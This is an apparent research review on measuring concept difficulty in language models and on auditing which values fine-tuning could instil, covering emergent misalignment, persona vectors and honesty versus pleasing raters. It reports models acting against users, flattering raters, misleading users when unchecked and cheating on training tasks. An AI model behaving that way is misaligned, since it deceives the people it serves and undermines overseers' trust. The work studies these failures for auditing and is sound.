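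A linear probe averaged 0.58 over six benchmarks, the same as a prediction from the model's loss. A small transformer that read activations from many layers averaged 0.79. On two sets of math problems, the linear probe was at chance while the transformer scored 0.78. A trained probe also worked on later checkpoints and cut evaluation time from about an hour to three minutes.

This is a useful way to monitor training, but it provides little evidence about how hard a concept is for the model. Part of the probe's score could come from recognizing questions that are difficult for most models. The transformer may also compute the difficulty of a question itself, as large probes can do with other concepts.

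### Facts a model half knows

A model may sometimes give a correct answer before it can do so reliably. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, tested whether these occasional correct answers predict how quickly fine-tuning teaches the fact. They used 800 terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a catalog of medical signs and symptoms that gives each term a code (ataxia is HP:0001251). Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's most probable answer was correct for only 22 of the terms.

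Before fine-tuning, they also sampled 50 answers from the model for each term. They counted the model as having *latent knowledge* of a code if at least one answer was correct. They then fine-tuned the model on all 800 facts for up to 20 epochs, or passes through the data.

| | With latent knowledge | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to learn a fact | 2.9 epochs | 11.4 epochs |
| Facts learned by epoch 20 | 98.4% | 69.7% |
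| Fastest learning | 21.1% of facts per epoch | 9.7% |

The effect also varied with the degree of latent knowledge. Among facts with latent knowledge, those the model got right in at least 10% of the samples took 1.0 epochs on average, and the others took 3.4.

Latent knowledge roughly measures the model's loss on a fact before training. If one answer in 50 is correct, the loss is about 5.6 bits, compared with 14.2 bits for a random choice among the ontology's 18,961 terms. It is therefore unsurprising that the model learned these facts sooner. But the result shows that two facts can both look unknown from the model's usual answers and still need very different amounts of training.

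Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi call latent knowledge the strongest predictor of learning speed, but this ranking depends on the units of measurement. In a statistical model that also included three measures of a term's popularity, latent knowledge multiplied the rate of learning by 2.7. Each standard deviation in the logarithm of the number of diseases annotated with the term multiplied it by 2.4. A term one standard deviation above the average therefore had 5.9 times the rate of a term one standard deviation below it, a larger difference than latent knowledge made. These ratios are averages over training, since the effects changed from epoch to epoch. Latent knowledge still helped predict learning speed among equally popular terms.

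In a second experiment, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi trained the model on 400 codes from the Gene Ontology and tested it on 379 others that it had got wrong. It gave the correct code for 22 of these at some point during training, and the rate was about 14 times as high for terms with latent knowledge as for terms without it (95% confidence interval 4 to 43). The training data didn't contain these codes, so some of the gains may be fluctuations that briefly made an already likely answer the most probable one. Of the 43 codes it had known at the start, the model got 24 wrong at some point, and latent knowledge gave no detectable protection against this.

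### The shortest program that performs a task

Another way to measure how much a model still lacks is to ask how long a program has to be to make it perform a task. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define the complexity of a task T for a model with weights θ as

C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T when it can use θ

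Like surplus description length, the length of the shortest program that gets a model to do a task requires a target. But the program can be anything that works, including a prompt, a set of training examples with instructions to train on them, or a list of changes to the weights. Nobody can compute this length in general, so every measured length is an upper bound.

A program that contains training examples stores them using the online code, so most of its length is an online codelength. This codelength differs from a probe's because the whole model learns and because the researchers can choose a small subset of the data.

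Short programs greatly improved the scores of models that had only been pre-trained. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the three models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without help. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the largest of them, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. On English-to-French translation, a program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo3-7B's score on a standard quality measure from 22.6 to 34.4.

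Reaching a model's best score required much longer programs. The table shows the best scores that Vergara-Browne and colleagues reached with two pre-trained models and the approximate program length at which each score leveled off.

| Pre-trained model and task | Best score | Program length |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-7B, math problems | 67.6% | 0.6 megabytes |
| Olmo3-7B, following instructions | 68.5% | 3 megabytes |
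| SmolLM3-3B, math problems | 58.4% | 6 gigabytes |

After post-training, which includes fine-tuning on instructions and reinforcement learning, scores were higher, and programs longer than about 1.25 kilobytes hardly improved them. SmolLM3, for example, reached 82.8% on the math problems.

The true complexity before post-training could be far below the measured 6 gigabytes, which would make the fall to kilobytes smaller than measured. Six gigabytes is about the size of all of SmolLM3's weights, so the measured program probably just contains a fully fine-tuned copy of the model. The math training set takes only about 4 megabytes, so a program that stored this data and exactly repeated the fine-tuning would reach the same score with less than a thousandth of the length.

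Both models' post-training also included the training data for the math and instruction tasks. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that this could partly explain the result. A short program should be enough to make a model perform a task it has already trained on.

### Eliciting and teaching

A short program suggests that the model already had most of what the task required. Donoway and colleagues predicted that eliciting an ability the model already has and teaching it a new one would have different patterns of excess description length, the information a model takes from its training data that helps it predict new examples. *Bits That Count*, the empirical companion to their paper, tested this on several families of models, with tasks that included arithmetic, reading comprehension and multi-step reasoning. Eliciting an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching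 one to a comparable level. In many cases a single example, worth a few bits, was enough to reach a large fraction of the model's maximum performance.

*Bits That Count* also reports controlled experiments in which the pattern depended on whether the model had relevant knowledge beforehand. These experiments address the concern that the result would be circular if an ability had been called "elicited" because it took little information. Excess description length is thus the measure with the most direct evidence for distinguishing the two kinds of learning.

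Counting trained parameters gives similar results. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could close up to half of the performance gap between a pre-trained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters. At 16 bits each, 10,000 parameters take up 20 kilobytes, which is in the size range of the shorter programs that Vergara-Browne and colleagues found.

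A few examples can still carry a lot of information. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct on step-by-step solutions written by DeepSeek R1, a stronger reasoning model. For the model with 32 billion parameters, 29 solutions were enough to bring out substantial reasoning performance. But 29 worked solutions contain far more text than 29 yes-or-no labels, and they could teach the model a method as well as elicit one it already had. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues more generally that better performance after fine-tuning or reinforcement learning doesn't by itself show whether the ability is new.

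The smaller Qwen models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, show a risk of relying on any measure based on loss. Their loss on new solutions improved, but their reasoning performance improved little or got worse. A codelength would show that they had learned something from the data but not that they had failed to learn what the researchers wanted, perhaps because much of the loss reflects the style of the solutions rather than whether they reach the right answer.

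### Readable gender and biased output

Research on social bias offers a lot of evidence about whether a model's internal representations match its behavior, but the results are mixed. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) cites a 2021 comparison of hundreds of trained models that found no reliable correlation between bias in representations and bias in applications. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) describes weak correlations in some studies of fine-tuned models and stronger ones in some studies that used prompts or asked for summaries. Most of this work measures associations between words, such as how close "doctor" is to "man", rather than codelength.

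Orgad and colleagues did use codelength, and their results show why studies can disagree. In one task, they fine-tuned RoBERTa to predict people's occupations from short biographies. For each occupation, they calculated how much better the model was at recognizing women in it than men. They measured bias as the correlation between this gap and the share of women in the occupation. A correlation of 0 would mean the model's errors don't follow the stereotype. They measured extractability by compression, so a higher number means the person's gender is easier to extract.

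They also tried changing the training data to reduce bias. They then froze all but the last layer of each fine-tuned model and retrained that layer on the original, unbalanced data.

| Training data | Compression of gender | Bias | Bias after retraining the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.1 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Balanced by repeating examples | 8.5 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Balanced by dropping examples | 3.6 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
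| Names and gendered words removed | 1.7 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Dropping examples reduced this kind of bias the most, yet gender remained nearly as easy to read as in the ordinary model. Most of the bias returned when the last layer could use gender again. In this case, the high compression correctly indicated that the model could easily become biased again, but it was a poor guide to the model's current behavior.

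The warning was imprecise. After retraining, the models in the last two rows were about equally biased by this measure, although gender was twice as easy to read in one as in the other. Across all the models, compression explained only 5% of the variance in bias before retraining and 30% after it.

The second task was to decide which person in a sentence "he" or "she" refers to. Bias was the difference in F-score between sentences that fit occupational stereotypes and sentences that go against them. Compression explained 82% of the variance in bias, but this correlation mostly reflects whether the training data included copies of sentences with the genders swapped. Models trained with the copies had compression of about 1.5 and bias of 2.3 to 2.4 points, while models trained without them had compression of 2.0 to 2.1 and bias of 6.6 to 7.3 points.

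The two probes also predicted different labels. The biography probe predicted the gender of the person described, which a model can represent without using it to guess an occupation. The pronoun probe predicted the gender stereotypically associated with an occupation, which is almost the same as the bias itself. This could explain much of the difference between 5% and 82%.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found that a retrieval model can use gender information without that use causing the model's bias. They studied 25 retrievers that started from versions of BERT differing only in their random seeds. How easily a probe could read gender from a retriever didn't correlate with its overall performance on two widely used search datasets, but correlated strongly with its performance on questions that require gender information, such as "who is the first foreign born first lady?"

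When Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues removed gender from the vectors, performance fell by 5 points on the gendered questions and stayed the same on neutral ones, so the retrievers had been using the information. But the performance gap between questions about men and questions about women remained. This conflicts with Orgad and colleagues' finding that bias fell when gender was harder to read. The method of removal doesn't explain the conflict, since Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues got equivalent results when they applied it to Orgad and colleagues' experiments. The retrieval gap more likely had another source, such as less informative articles about women.

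The study covers only one retriever architecture, in English, and its removal method can miss gender information that the model stores nonlinearly. The retrievers' performance on individual datasets varied widely between seeds, even though their training losses were identical, so a study with only one or two retrievers could easily have found a misleading relationship.

*It's How You Ask* (2026) gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct messages that differed in gender-associated features of writing style and in whether they were signed with a man's or a woman's name. Probes identified the style with more than 96% accuracy and the gender of the name with at most about 72%. Only the style affected the model's answers, but a comparison of two concepts can't show that this was because probes could read it more accurately. An auditor who found that a probe could read the name's gender well above chance might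 have wrongly expected the name to affect the answers.

### Easier to read but less used

Training can also make a concept easier to extract from a model while reducing its effect on the model's behavior, as Mendelson and Belinkov found with BERT's overlap shortcut. However, their evidence across debiasing methods is weak, because the seven correlations between extractability and robustness range from −0.26 to 0.76 and none is statistically significant at the 5% level.

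In a better test, Mendelson and Belinkov kept the debiasing method the same and varied only how strongly it discouraged the shortcut. As they increased this strength in four steps, overlap became steadily easier to read from BERT's representations. Other linguistic properties, such as tense, were hardly easier to read in the debiased models than in the ordinary one, so the effect wasn't just a general improvement in the representations.

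The pattern did not hold for two of the debiasing methods on another dataset. They made overlap slightly harder to read than ordinary fine-tuning did, but still raised accuracy on the misleading examples from 48% to 56% and 62%. A model can therefore come to rely less on a shortcut without the shortcut becoming more readable.

The reverse can happen too. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) studied how language models represent the words "black" and "white" when they could refer to either race or color. Aligned models were less likely to represent the words as racial, yet they showed more implicit racial bias in word-association tests. Based on experiments that steered the models' activations towards race, the paper suggests that a model may need to recognize race to suppress a stereotype. This resembles the possible explanation for BERT's overlap shortcut.

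In Orgad and colleagues' occupation task, changes to the last layer are a simpler and sufficient explanation. They also trained only a last layer on top of an unchanged RoBERTa, and balancing the data by dropping examples reduced bias there as well. The representations and their codelengths were identical with and without balancing, so a probe on those representations couldn't have detected the change in behavior.

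The measures have so far been better at predicting how quickly a model can learn something than what it currently does. Latent knowledge predicted how fast a model learned individual facts, and excess description length distinguished eliciting from teaching. Codelengths from fixed representations gave some indication of how biased a model would become if its last layer were retrained, but they can miss what full fine-tuning will add. Before fine-tuning on the pronoun task, a probe on RoBERTa did no better than the uniform code at predicting which gender people associate with an occupation. This may be partly because the probe had few occupations to learn from and was tested on new ones. After ordinary fine-tuning, a probe could predict the stereotype, and the model's answers followed it.

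## Auditing which values a model could adopt

Auditors would like to know which values a model could adopt before it undergoes the training that would show this. The closest evidence comes from *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions but only 6% of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course.

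### General and narrow solutions

At least two rules fit the insecure-code data. The narrow rule is to write insecure code when someone asks for code, and the general rule is to act against the user whatever the request.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues argue that a model learns the general rule instead of the narrow one because the general rule is easier for it. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo, Turner and colleagues found the general solution much easier to reach, by measures of efficiency and stability. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes a related result, that gradient descent finds steeper paths to a lower loss when it shifts character traits the model already represents than when it learns the narrow behavior. If so, the model has less to learn before it can apply the general rule, because pre-training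 has already supplied most of what the rule requires.

Zhang and colleagues looked for training runs that ended in a different solution. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, and searched for pairs of runs in which one had both lower training loss and better behavior on general questions. The largest such difference shrank as they evaluated more answers, so it was probably mostly noise. This is only weak support for the general solution being easier, since changing the schedule doesn't specifically push training towards a narrow rule.

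Nadaf provides causal evidence from one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The model read identical responses after two instructions, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. The differences in its activations gave a small set of "persona" directions, which were similar across four unrelated subjects. Removing these directions throughout harmful fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding the persona directions to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

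But with the general rule blocked, the model didn't learn the narrow one either, as it should have if the general rule were only the easier of the two. The narrow rule may have needed more training, or it may depend on the same directions as the general one. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues' method did remove the general behavior and keep the narrow one.

Another of Nadaf's results better fits the comparison of how hard narrow and general rules are to compute. Spreading a fixed number of harmful examples over four subjects produced more general misalignment than either the combined effects of separate training runs or the variety of the data could explain. A general rule covers all four subjects without the separate addition that a narrow rule needs for each one.

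### Evidence against an easy general rule

The order in which models learn the two rules is harder to explain. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and compared them with copies trained on secure code. Where misalignment appeared, the model had learned an average of 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint before the misalignment became statistically significant. Only two models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned with both random seeds.

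This could mean that the general rule is harder and that models adopt it only after seeing enough data. Each model saw every example once, in batches of 128, so the first eight steps covered only about 1,000 of the 5,400 examples. Small shifts in behavior may also have begun earlier without reaching significance.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, doubt that there is one general rule. They fine-tuned several models on four harmful datasets and rated the models' answers to 822 user requests. Answers were more harmful when the request was closer to the training data in the original model's activations, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. The misalignment directions also varied with the dataset. In one 32-billion-parameter model, the directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those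 from medical advice and insecure code had one of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice increased misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%.

The correlation of −0.73 is for averages over groups of up to 20 requests, at the layer where it was strongest, so distance predicts individual answers less well. For three of the datasets, the closer requests were also more open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer. Li and colleagues also argue that fine-tuning doesn't simply create an evil persona, because models that are only instructed to be evil don't show the same relationship with distance. This difference holds on average, but for Olmo-3.1-32B the correlation was −0.66 with the instruction and −0.65 after fine-tuning.

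These results suggest that "general" and "narrow" are two ends of a scale. An auditor therefore needs to know both which rule the model learned and how broadly it applies.

### Task difficulty and the pre-training mix

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, measured how far misalignment spreads. They combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization) and fine-tuned a model on harmful answers for each combination. Misalignment spread more easily to the same task in another subject than to another task.

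One experiment controlled difficulty by training a small model from scratch on artificial sequences. Every task had two acceptable answers, such as the last or the first item that met some rule. The model first learned to prefer the usual answer in every task and domain, and fine-tuning then taught it the alternative in one task and domain. When the model had learned a task well before fine-tuning, the alternative spread further to other domains. This relationship was weaker after adjusting for how much the model had changed in the fine-tuning domain, and it rests on only six tasks.

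The pre-training mix mattered mainly for the hardest task. When Askin and colleagues raised the share of alternative answers in pre-training from 32.5% to 100%, the spread to other domains stayed between 15% and 18% for the easiest task but rose from about 7% to 15% for the hardest. As a share of the change in the fine-tuned domain, the spread for the hardest task rose from 20% to 37%, so stronger fine-tuning doesn't fully explain the increase.

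Neither answer was harmful, so this experiment tests how a change in behavior spreads rather than how a model adopts a value. Askin and colleagues suggest that a well-learned task may rely on computations shared across domains, so changing them in one domain would also change them in others. How easy a concept is to compute could then affect both whether a model adopts it and how widely the model applies it.

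### Measuring traits with persona vectors

A *persona vector* is a direction in a model's activations associated with a trait such as sycophancy. Runjin Chen and colleagues developed the method in 2025 for models that follow instructions. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, adapted it to models that have only been pre-trained. It has three main steps:

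1. Write prompts that bring out the trait and prompts that suppress it, and have the model respond to both.
2. Use a second model to discard responses that are incoherent or don't show the intended behavior.
3. Average the activations for each kind of response, and subtract one average from the other.

Adding the vector to the activations while the model writes strengthens the trait, and subtracting the vector weakens it. Beckmann and Butlin report that, in the original work, vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination predicted the personality shifts that narrow fine-tuning produced.

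*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced similar directions back to pre-training text. Strengthening individual directions produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models, and adjusting them brought misaligned models back to near their original rates. Among a million web documents, those most closely associated with the directions featured villains and harmful behavior such as domination. This fits the idea that pre-training makes a general harmful character easy to learn.

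Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test on values in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*. They trained models on 49 values from Anthropic's constitution, one value at a time, and measured how each training run changed the models' choices on 66 values. Each test scenario forced a choice between two actions, each consistent with a different value. They scored the change on each value, where 0.5 meant training had closed half the remaining gap to always acting on that value, and −1 meant the model no longer acted on it at all.

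They then tested whether similarities between values, measured before this training, predicted the changes. Similarities between written descriptions had a rank correlation of only 0.05 with the changes. The best methods based on activations reached 0.45, where the highest possible correlation for any measure that treats similarity as symmetric was 0.89. Activations therefore help predict which values will change together, but 0.45 is too low to predict most individual changes reliably. Similarity to a trained value also isn't the same as hardness.

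### The audit argument

An auditor could estimate each value's fixed complexity in bits and its loss per example, and predict that the model will adopt the value with the lowest total over all the training examples. Suppose developers fine-tune a model on answers that experts have labeled as honest or dishonest, and the competing values are honesty and pleasing the rater. The auditor estimates a fixed complexity of 900 bits for honesty and 300 bits for pleasing the rater. Honesty always predicts the label, while pleasing the rater gets about 1.3% of the examples wrong, which adds a loss of about 0.1 bits per example.

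By the formula that Marty and colleagues tested on colored digits, the model should switch from pleasing to honesty at (900 − 300) / 0.1 = 6,000 examples. This prediction depends on five premises:

- Auditors can write each value as a labeled concept.
- A value's measured hardness carries over to learning in competition.
- Detecting what a value is about is a step towards pursuing it.
- The list of candidate values is complete.
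- The ranking survives further training.

### Writing a value as a labeled concept

An honest answer reports what the model considers most probable, which auditors can't observe directly. They can partly get around this by planting errors. In Friedl and colleagues' example of a model that checks code for an engineer, an auditor could insert faults that the engineer would overlook. An honest model would report the faults, while a model that aims to please the engineer would say the code works. The auditor also has to confirm that the model can find the faults, because a model that misses them is being honest when it approves the code.

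Labels can also be narrower than the intended value. For example, Wu and Wei's sycophancy labels depended only on whether the user's claim was false. A broad label such as "misaligned" can instead group different behaviors together. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares fine-tuned models with the same misalignment rate on eight standard questions and finds that they misbehave in different ways. Written descriptions gave poor predictions in Liu and colleagues' study, which is another reason to define values through examples of behavior.

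Auditors can compare honesty with pleasing people without a label that captures everything people mean by honesty. They only need cases in which the honest answer differs from the pleasing one. This makes the task feasible, but it limits the conclusion to similar cases, since a model that is honest about faulty code might still flatter someone about a poem.

### From measured hardness to learning in competition

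The evidence for this premise comes mainly from concepts simpler than values, such as the grammatical rules that Lovering and colleagues studied and the colored digits that Marty and colleagues studied.

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests ways to predict which of 16 kinds of misbehavior will increase after fine-tuning, across 17 models and 32 datasets. One measure was how often a model chose the bad answer to multiple-choice questions before fine-tuning. Given one case in which the behavior increased and one in which it didn't, this measure alone ranked them correctly only 41% of the time, worse than chance. A model that already chooses many bad answers may have less room to get worse.

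Reading the training data worked much better. An AI agent inspected each dataset and rated how strongly and broadly it encouraged misbehavior. A simple statistical predictor combined these ratings with the model's initial behavior and how often each kind of misbehavior had increased in earlier runs. It ranked 80% of pairs correctly on new datasets and on models stronger than those used to fit it. Differences between datasets mattered more than differences between models or kinds of misbehavior, so an audit that measures only the model may miss most of what determines the result.

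Measurements at the start of training can also be misleading. Nadaf found that the first fine-tuning update predicted how the probabilities of misaligned answers would change on different questions, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.80. Most of this correlation reflected how easily any training could shift the model's answers to a question. When the fine-tuned models wrote answers freely, those trained on insecure code were misaligned 1.8 to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0% for those trained on the same code with an educational purpose.

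Defenders of the premise can reply that codelength measures learning and initial behavior doesn't, so the failure of that cruder measure doesn't refute codelength. But Qiu and colleagues found that an easier concept can delay the learning of a harder one. If this competition doubles honesty's actual codelength to 1,800 bits, the switch happens at 15,000 examples instead of 6,000.

| Examples | Pleasing | Honesty, estimated | Honesty, actual |
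|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 600 bits | 900 bits | 1,800 bits |
| 10,000 | 1,300 | 900 | 1,800 |
| 20,000 | 2,300 | 900 | 1,800 |

With 10,000 examples, the auditor would predict that the model learns honesty, but it would learn to please. The same error wouldn't change the prediction with 3,000 or 20,000 examples.

### From detecting to pursuing

Being able to read from a model both what is true and what a rater would like doesn't show which one the model pursues. A model that aims to please the rater has to predict what the rater would like, but an honest model may need the same prediction to be tactful. A flattering model may also need to compute what is true to avoid being caught.

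It can also be unclear whose preferences a probe detects. Beckmann and Butlin describe a direction that tracks how much a model likes a task. In the ordinary assistant, it is strongly active for creative writing and weakly active for writing a phishing email. When the model takes on an evil persona, the same direction becomes strongly active for phishing. An auditor who measured it only in the ordinary assistant would learn what that character prefers, but not whether training could bring out a different character.

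Steering experiments support the premise better, since adding a persona direction can change a model's behavior without training. But researchers derive persona vectors from differences in how the model itself responds or in how it represents the speaker, so a probe that recognizes flattery in other people's writing may find a different direction. Even measures of the model's own behavior can disagree. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that the share of prompted responses expressing a trait didn't appear to track how strongly the trait's vector could steer the model.

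A more cautious version of the premise is more plausible. A model can't act on a distinction that it doesn't compute, so the number of bits it needs to learn to detect the distinction should be a lower bound on the number it needs to learn to act on it. In the honesty example, learning to detect an honest answer might take 900 bits, and learning to give one might take another 900. The bound could help auditors rule out values that are too hard to learn from the planned data, but it doesn't help much in choosing between two values that the model can already detect. It also fails if the probe can't decode the information in the form the model stores it.

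### Completeness of the list

A list of candidate values can easily be incomplete. Betley and colleagues found emergent misalignment by accident, and someone listing what a model might learn from insecure code could easily have left out a general tendency to harm people.

Consider a third value in the honesty example, "say what a well-informed rater would like". It usually agrees with honesty, but not when well-informed people prefer a comforting falsehood. Suppose it takes a fixed 500 bits, plus a penalty of 0.02 bits per example. Its total drops below the total for pleasing ordinary raters at 2,500 examples and stays below the total for honesty until 20,000. At 10,000 examples it takes 700 bits, compared with 900 for honesty, so the auditor's prediction would be wrong even if both original estimates were exact.

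No one can list every value, but some tests don't require a complete list. If a fine-tuned model's errors fit none of the candidates, the list is incomplete. Chen and colleagues also suggest predicting whether a dataset will cause any misalignment. Their measure of how broadly the data encouraged misbehavior correlated at 0.79 with the number of kinds of misbehavior that increased. They built this measure from the 16 kinds on their list, so it still needs testing on kinds the list leaves out.

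### Stability under further training

Some of the relevant representations are stable across training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted working persona vectors from OLMo-3-7B after only 0.22% of its pre-training. Those vectors still steered the finished chat model, although their cosine similarity with the vectors from the end of pre-training was only about 0.3.

The strength of different traits changed much more. The steering effect for evil leveled off early in pre-training, while the effect for humor had barely emerged by the end. Fine-tuning on example conversations then strengthened the effects for evil, sycophancy and humor but weakened the one for impoliteness. The next stage, which trained the model to prefer some answers over others, reduced the effects for evil and sycophancy. A ranking of these traits would therefore depend on when in training someone measured them.

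A model that behaves well at first can still become misaligned through later training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compares four models with different pre-training, including one trained on extra text about well-behaved AI. Some were much less misaligned than others before fine-tuning, but all four became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three harmful datasets.

Training can also change which rules go together. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes experiments by Anthropic researchers in which a model that learned to cheat on its training tasks became misaligned more generally. The general misalignment disappeared when additional documents broke the model's association between this cheating and bad behavior. In another experiment, standard alignment training made a model behave safely in chats, but the model remained misaligned when carrying out tasks as an agent.

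Auditors can repeat the measurements after each stage of training. This is reasonable but takes a lot of compute. If one codelength takes ten fine-tuning runs, then measuring two values at four stages takes 80 runs, not counting repeats with new random seeds.

### A defensible procedure

An audit shouldn't depend on all five premises being true. It can use hardness to make a prediction and then test that prediction on the model itself:

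1. **Read the training data and list the candidate values.** Include narrow and general versions of each value, and record a forecast based on the data alone. The hardness measurements should improve on this forecast, since otherwise they add cost without useful information.

2. **Collect examples on which the values disagree.** Use several topics and formats, and keep some of them out of training. Match the lengths of the prompts and responses. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* finds that longer test prompts substantially change measured misalignment. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost immediately, but differences in response length largely explained the result.

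3. **Measure learning curves at several dataset sizes.** Use the model and training method that the developers plan to use. Repeat the measurements with different seeds and report a range for each fixed cost. A range of 900 to 1,800 bits for honesty gives a range of 6,000 to 15,000 examples for the switch.

4. **Add control labels.** Labels drawn at random for each example should offer no savings on new data. Labels for surface properties, such as response length or agreement with the user, help to show whether the model has found a shortcut.

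5. **Intervene on the activations.** Find a direction for each value and test whether changing it affects the model's choices on new examples where the values disagree. Compare the effect with that of random directions of the same size. If nothing changes, the auditors may have found the wrong direction.

6. **Fine-tune a copy of the model as a test.** Write down the predicted result first, and save checkpoints throughout the run. Test the model in open-ended conversations and agent tasks as well as with multiple-choice questions.

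The test run has to be able to show which estimate is right. With 1,000 examples, the model should learn to please whether honesty takes 900 or 1,800 bits, so the run would not distinguish between the two estimates. A run with 10,000 examples could distinguish them.

Auditors can also use a smaller run in which the values disagree on a larger share of the examples. If pleasing gives the wrong answer on 11% of the examples instead of 1.3%, its penalty rises to about 0.5 bits per example. The predicted switch happens at 1,200 examples if honesty takes 900 bits, and at 3,000 if it takes 1,800, so a run with 2,000 examples would be enough to test the difference. The auditors would still rely on the formula to apply the result to the original mix of data.

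Testing a smaller model saves money but is riskier. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments with insecure code, only the largest models consistently became misaligned, so a test on a smaller model could have missed the problem.

Predicting how a dataset would change a model, without fine-tuning on it, can help decide which datasets to test first. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) presents a method that took 449 seconds of GPU time for one model, compared with 2,519 for fine-tuning. In one test on another model, it predicted that an unintended behavior would occur 23.2% of the time, but the rate after fine-tuning was 63.4%. The method is better suited to screening data than to approving it, because it correctly predicted an increase but greatly underestimated its size.

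### False alarms and misses

A false alarm would be a prediction that the model will learn to please people when it stays honest. This could happen if the model easily detects what raters want but uses the information only to explain things tactfully, or if a probe classifies long or polite answers as flattery. The intervention and the test run should catch many such cases, but they add work and may cause a delay.

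An audit could wrongly predict that a model will learn to be honest when it instead learns to please people. The auditors may have underestimated how hard honesty is for the model to compute, left the value it adopts off their list, or stopped the test run too early. They may also have tested the wrong situations. A model could be honest in short chats but mislead users during long tasks, or mislead them only when it expects nobody to check. If a failure occurs in 1% of relevant situations, auditors need about 300 independent tests for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

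Even a useful forecast can produce many false alarms and misses. Chen and colleagues' best method was correct about 70% of the time on a test set with equal numbers of cases where misbehavior did and didn't increase. In their original test set, misbehavior increased in about 22% of cases. At that rate, if the method is equally accurate for both kinds of case, 1,000 cases would produce about 154 correct alarms, 234 false alarms and 66 misses.

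Acting on a correct warning may not solve the problem either. When Chen and colleagues used their forecasts to remove suspicious training examples, the resulting models usually did better on multiple-choice questions, but in simulated conversations with one model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

Auditors can reduce misses by accepting more false alarms. In the honesty example, a cautious auditor would plan for the higher estimate of 1,800 bits and ask for more than 15,000 examples. If the true figure is 900 bits, the developers will have collected about 9,000 more examples than they needed.
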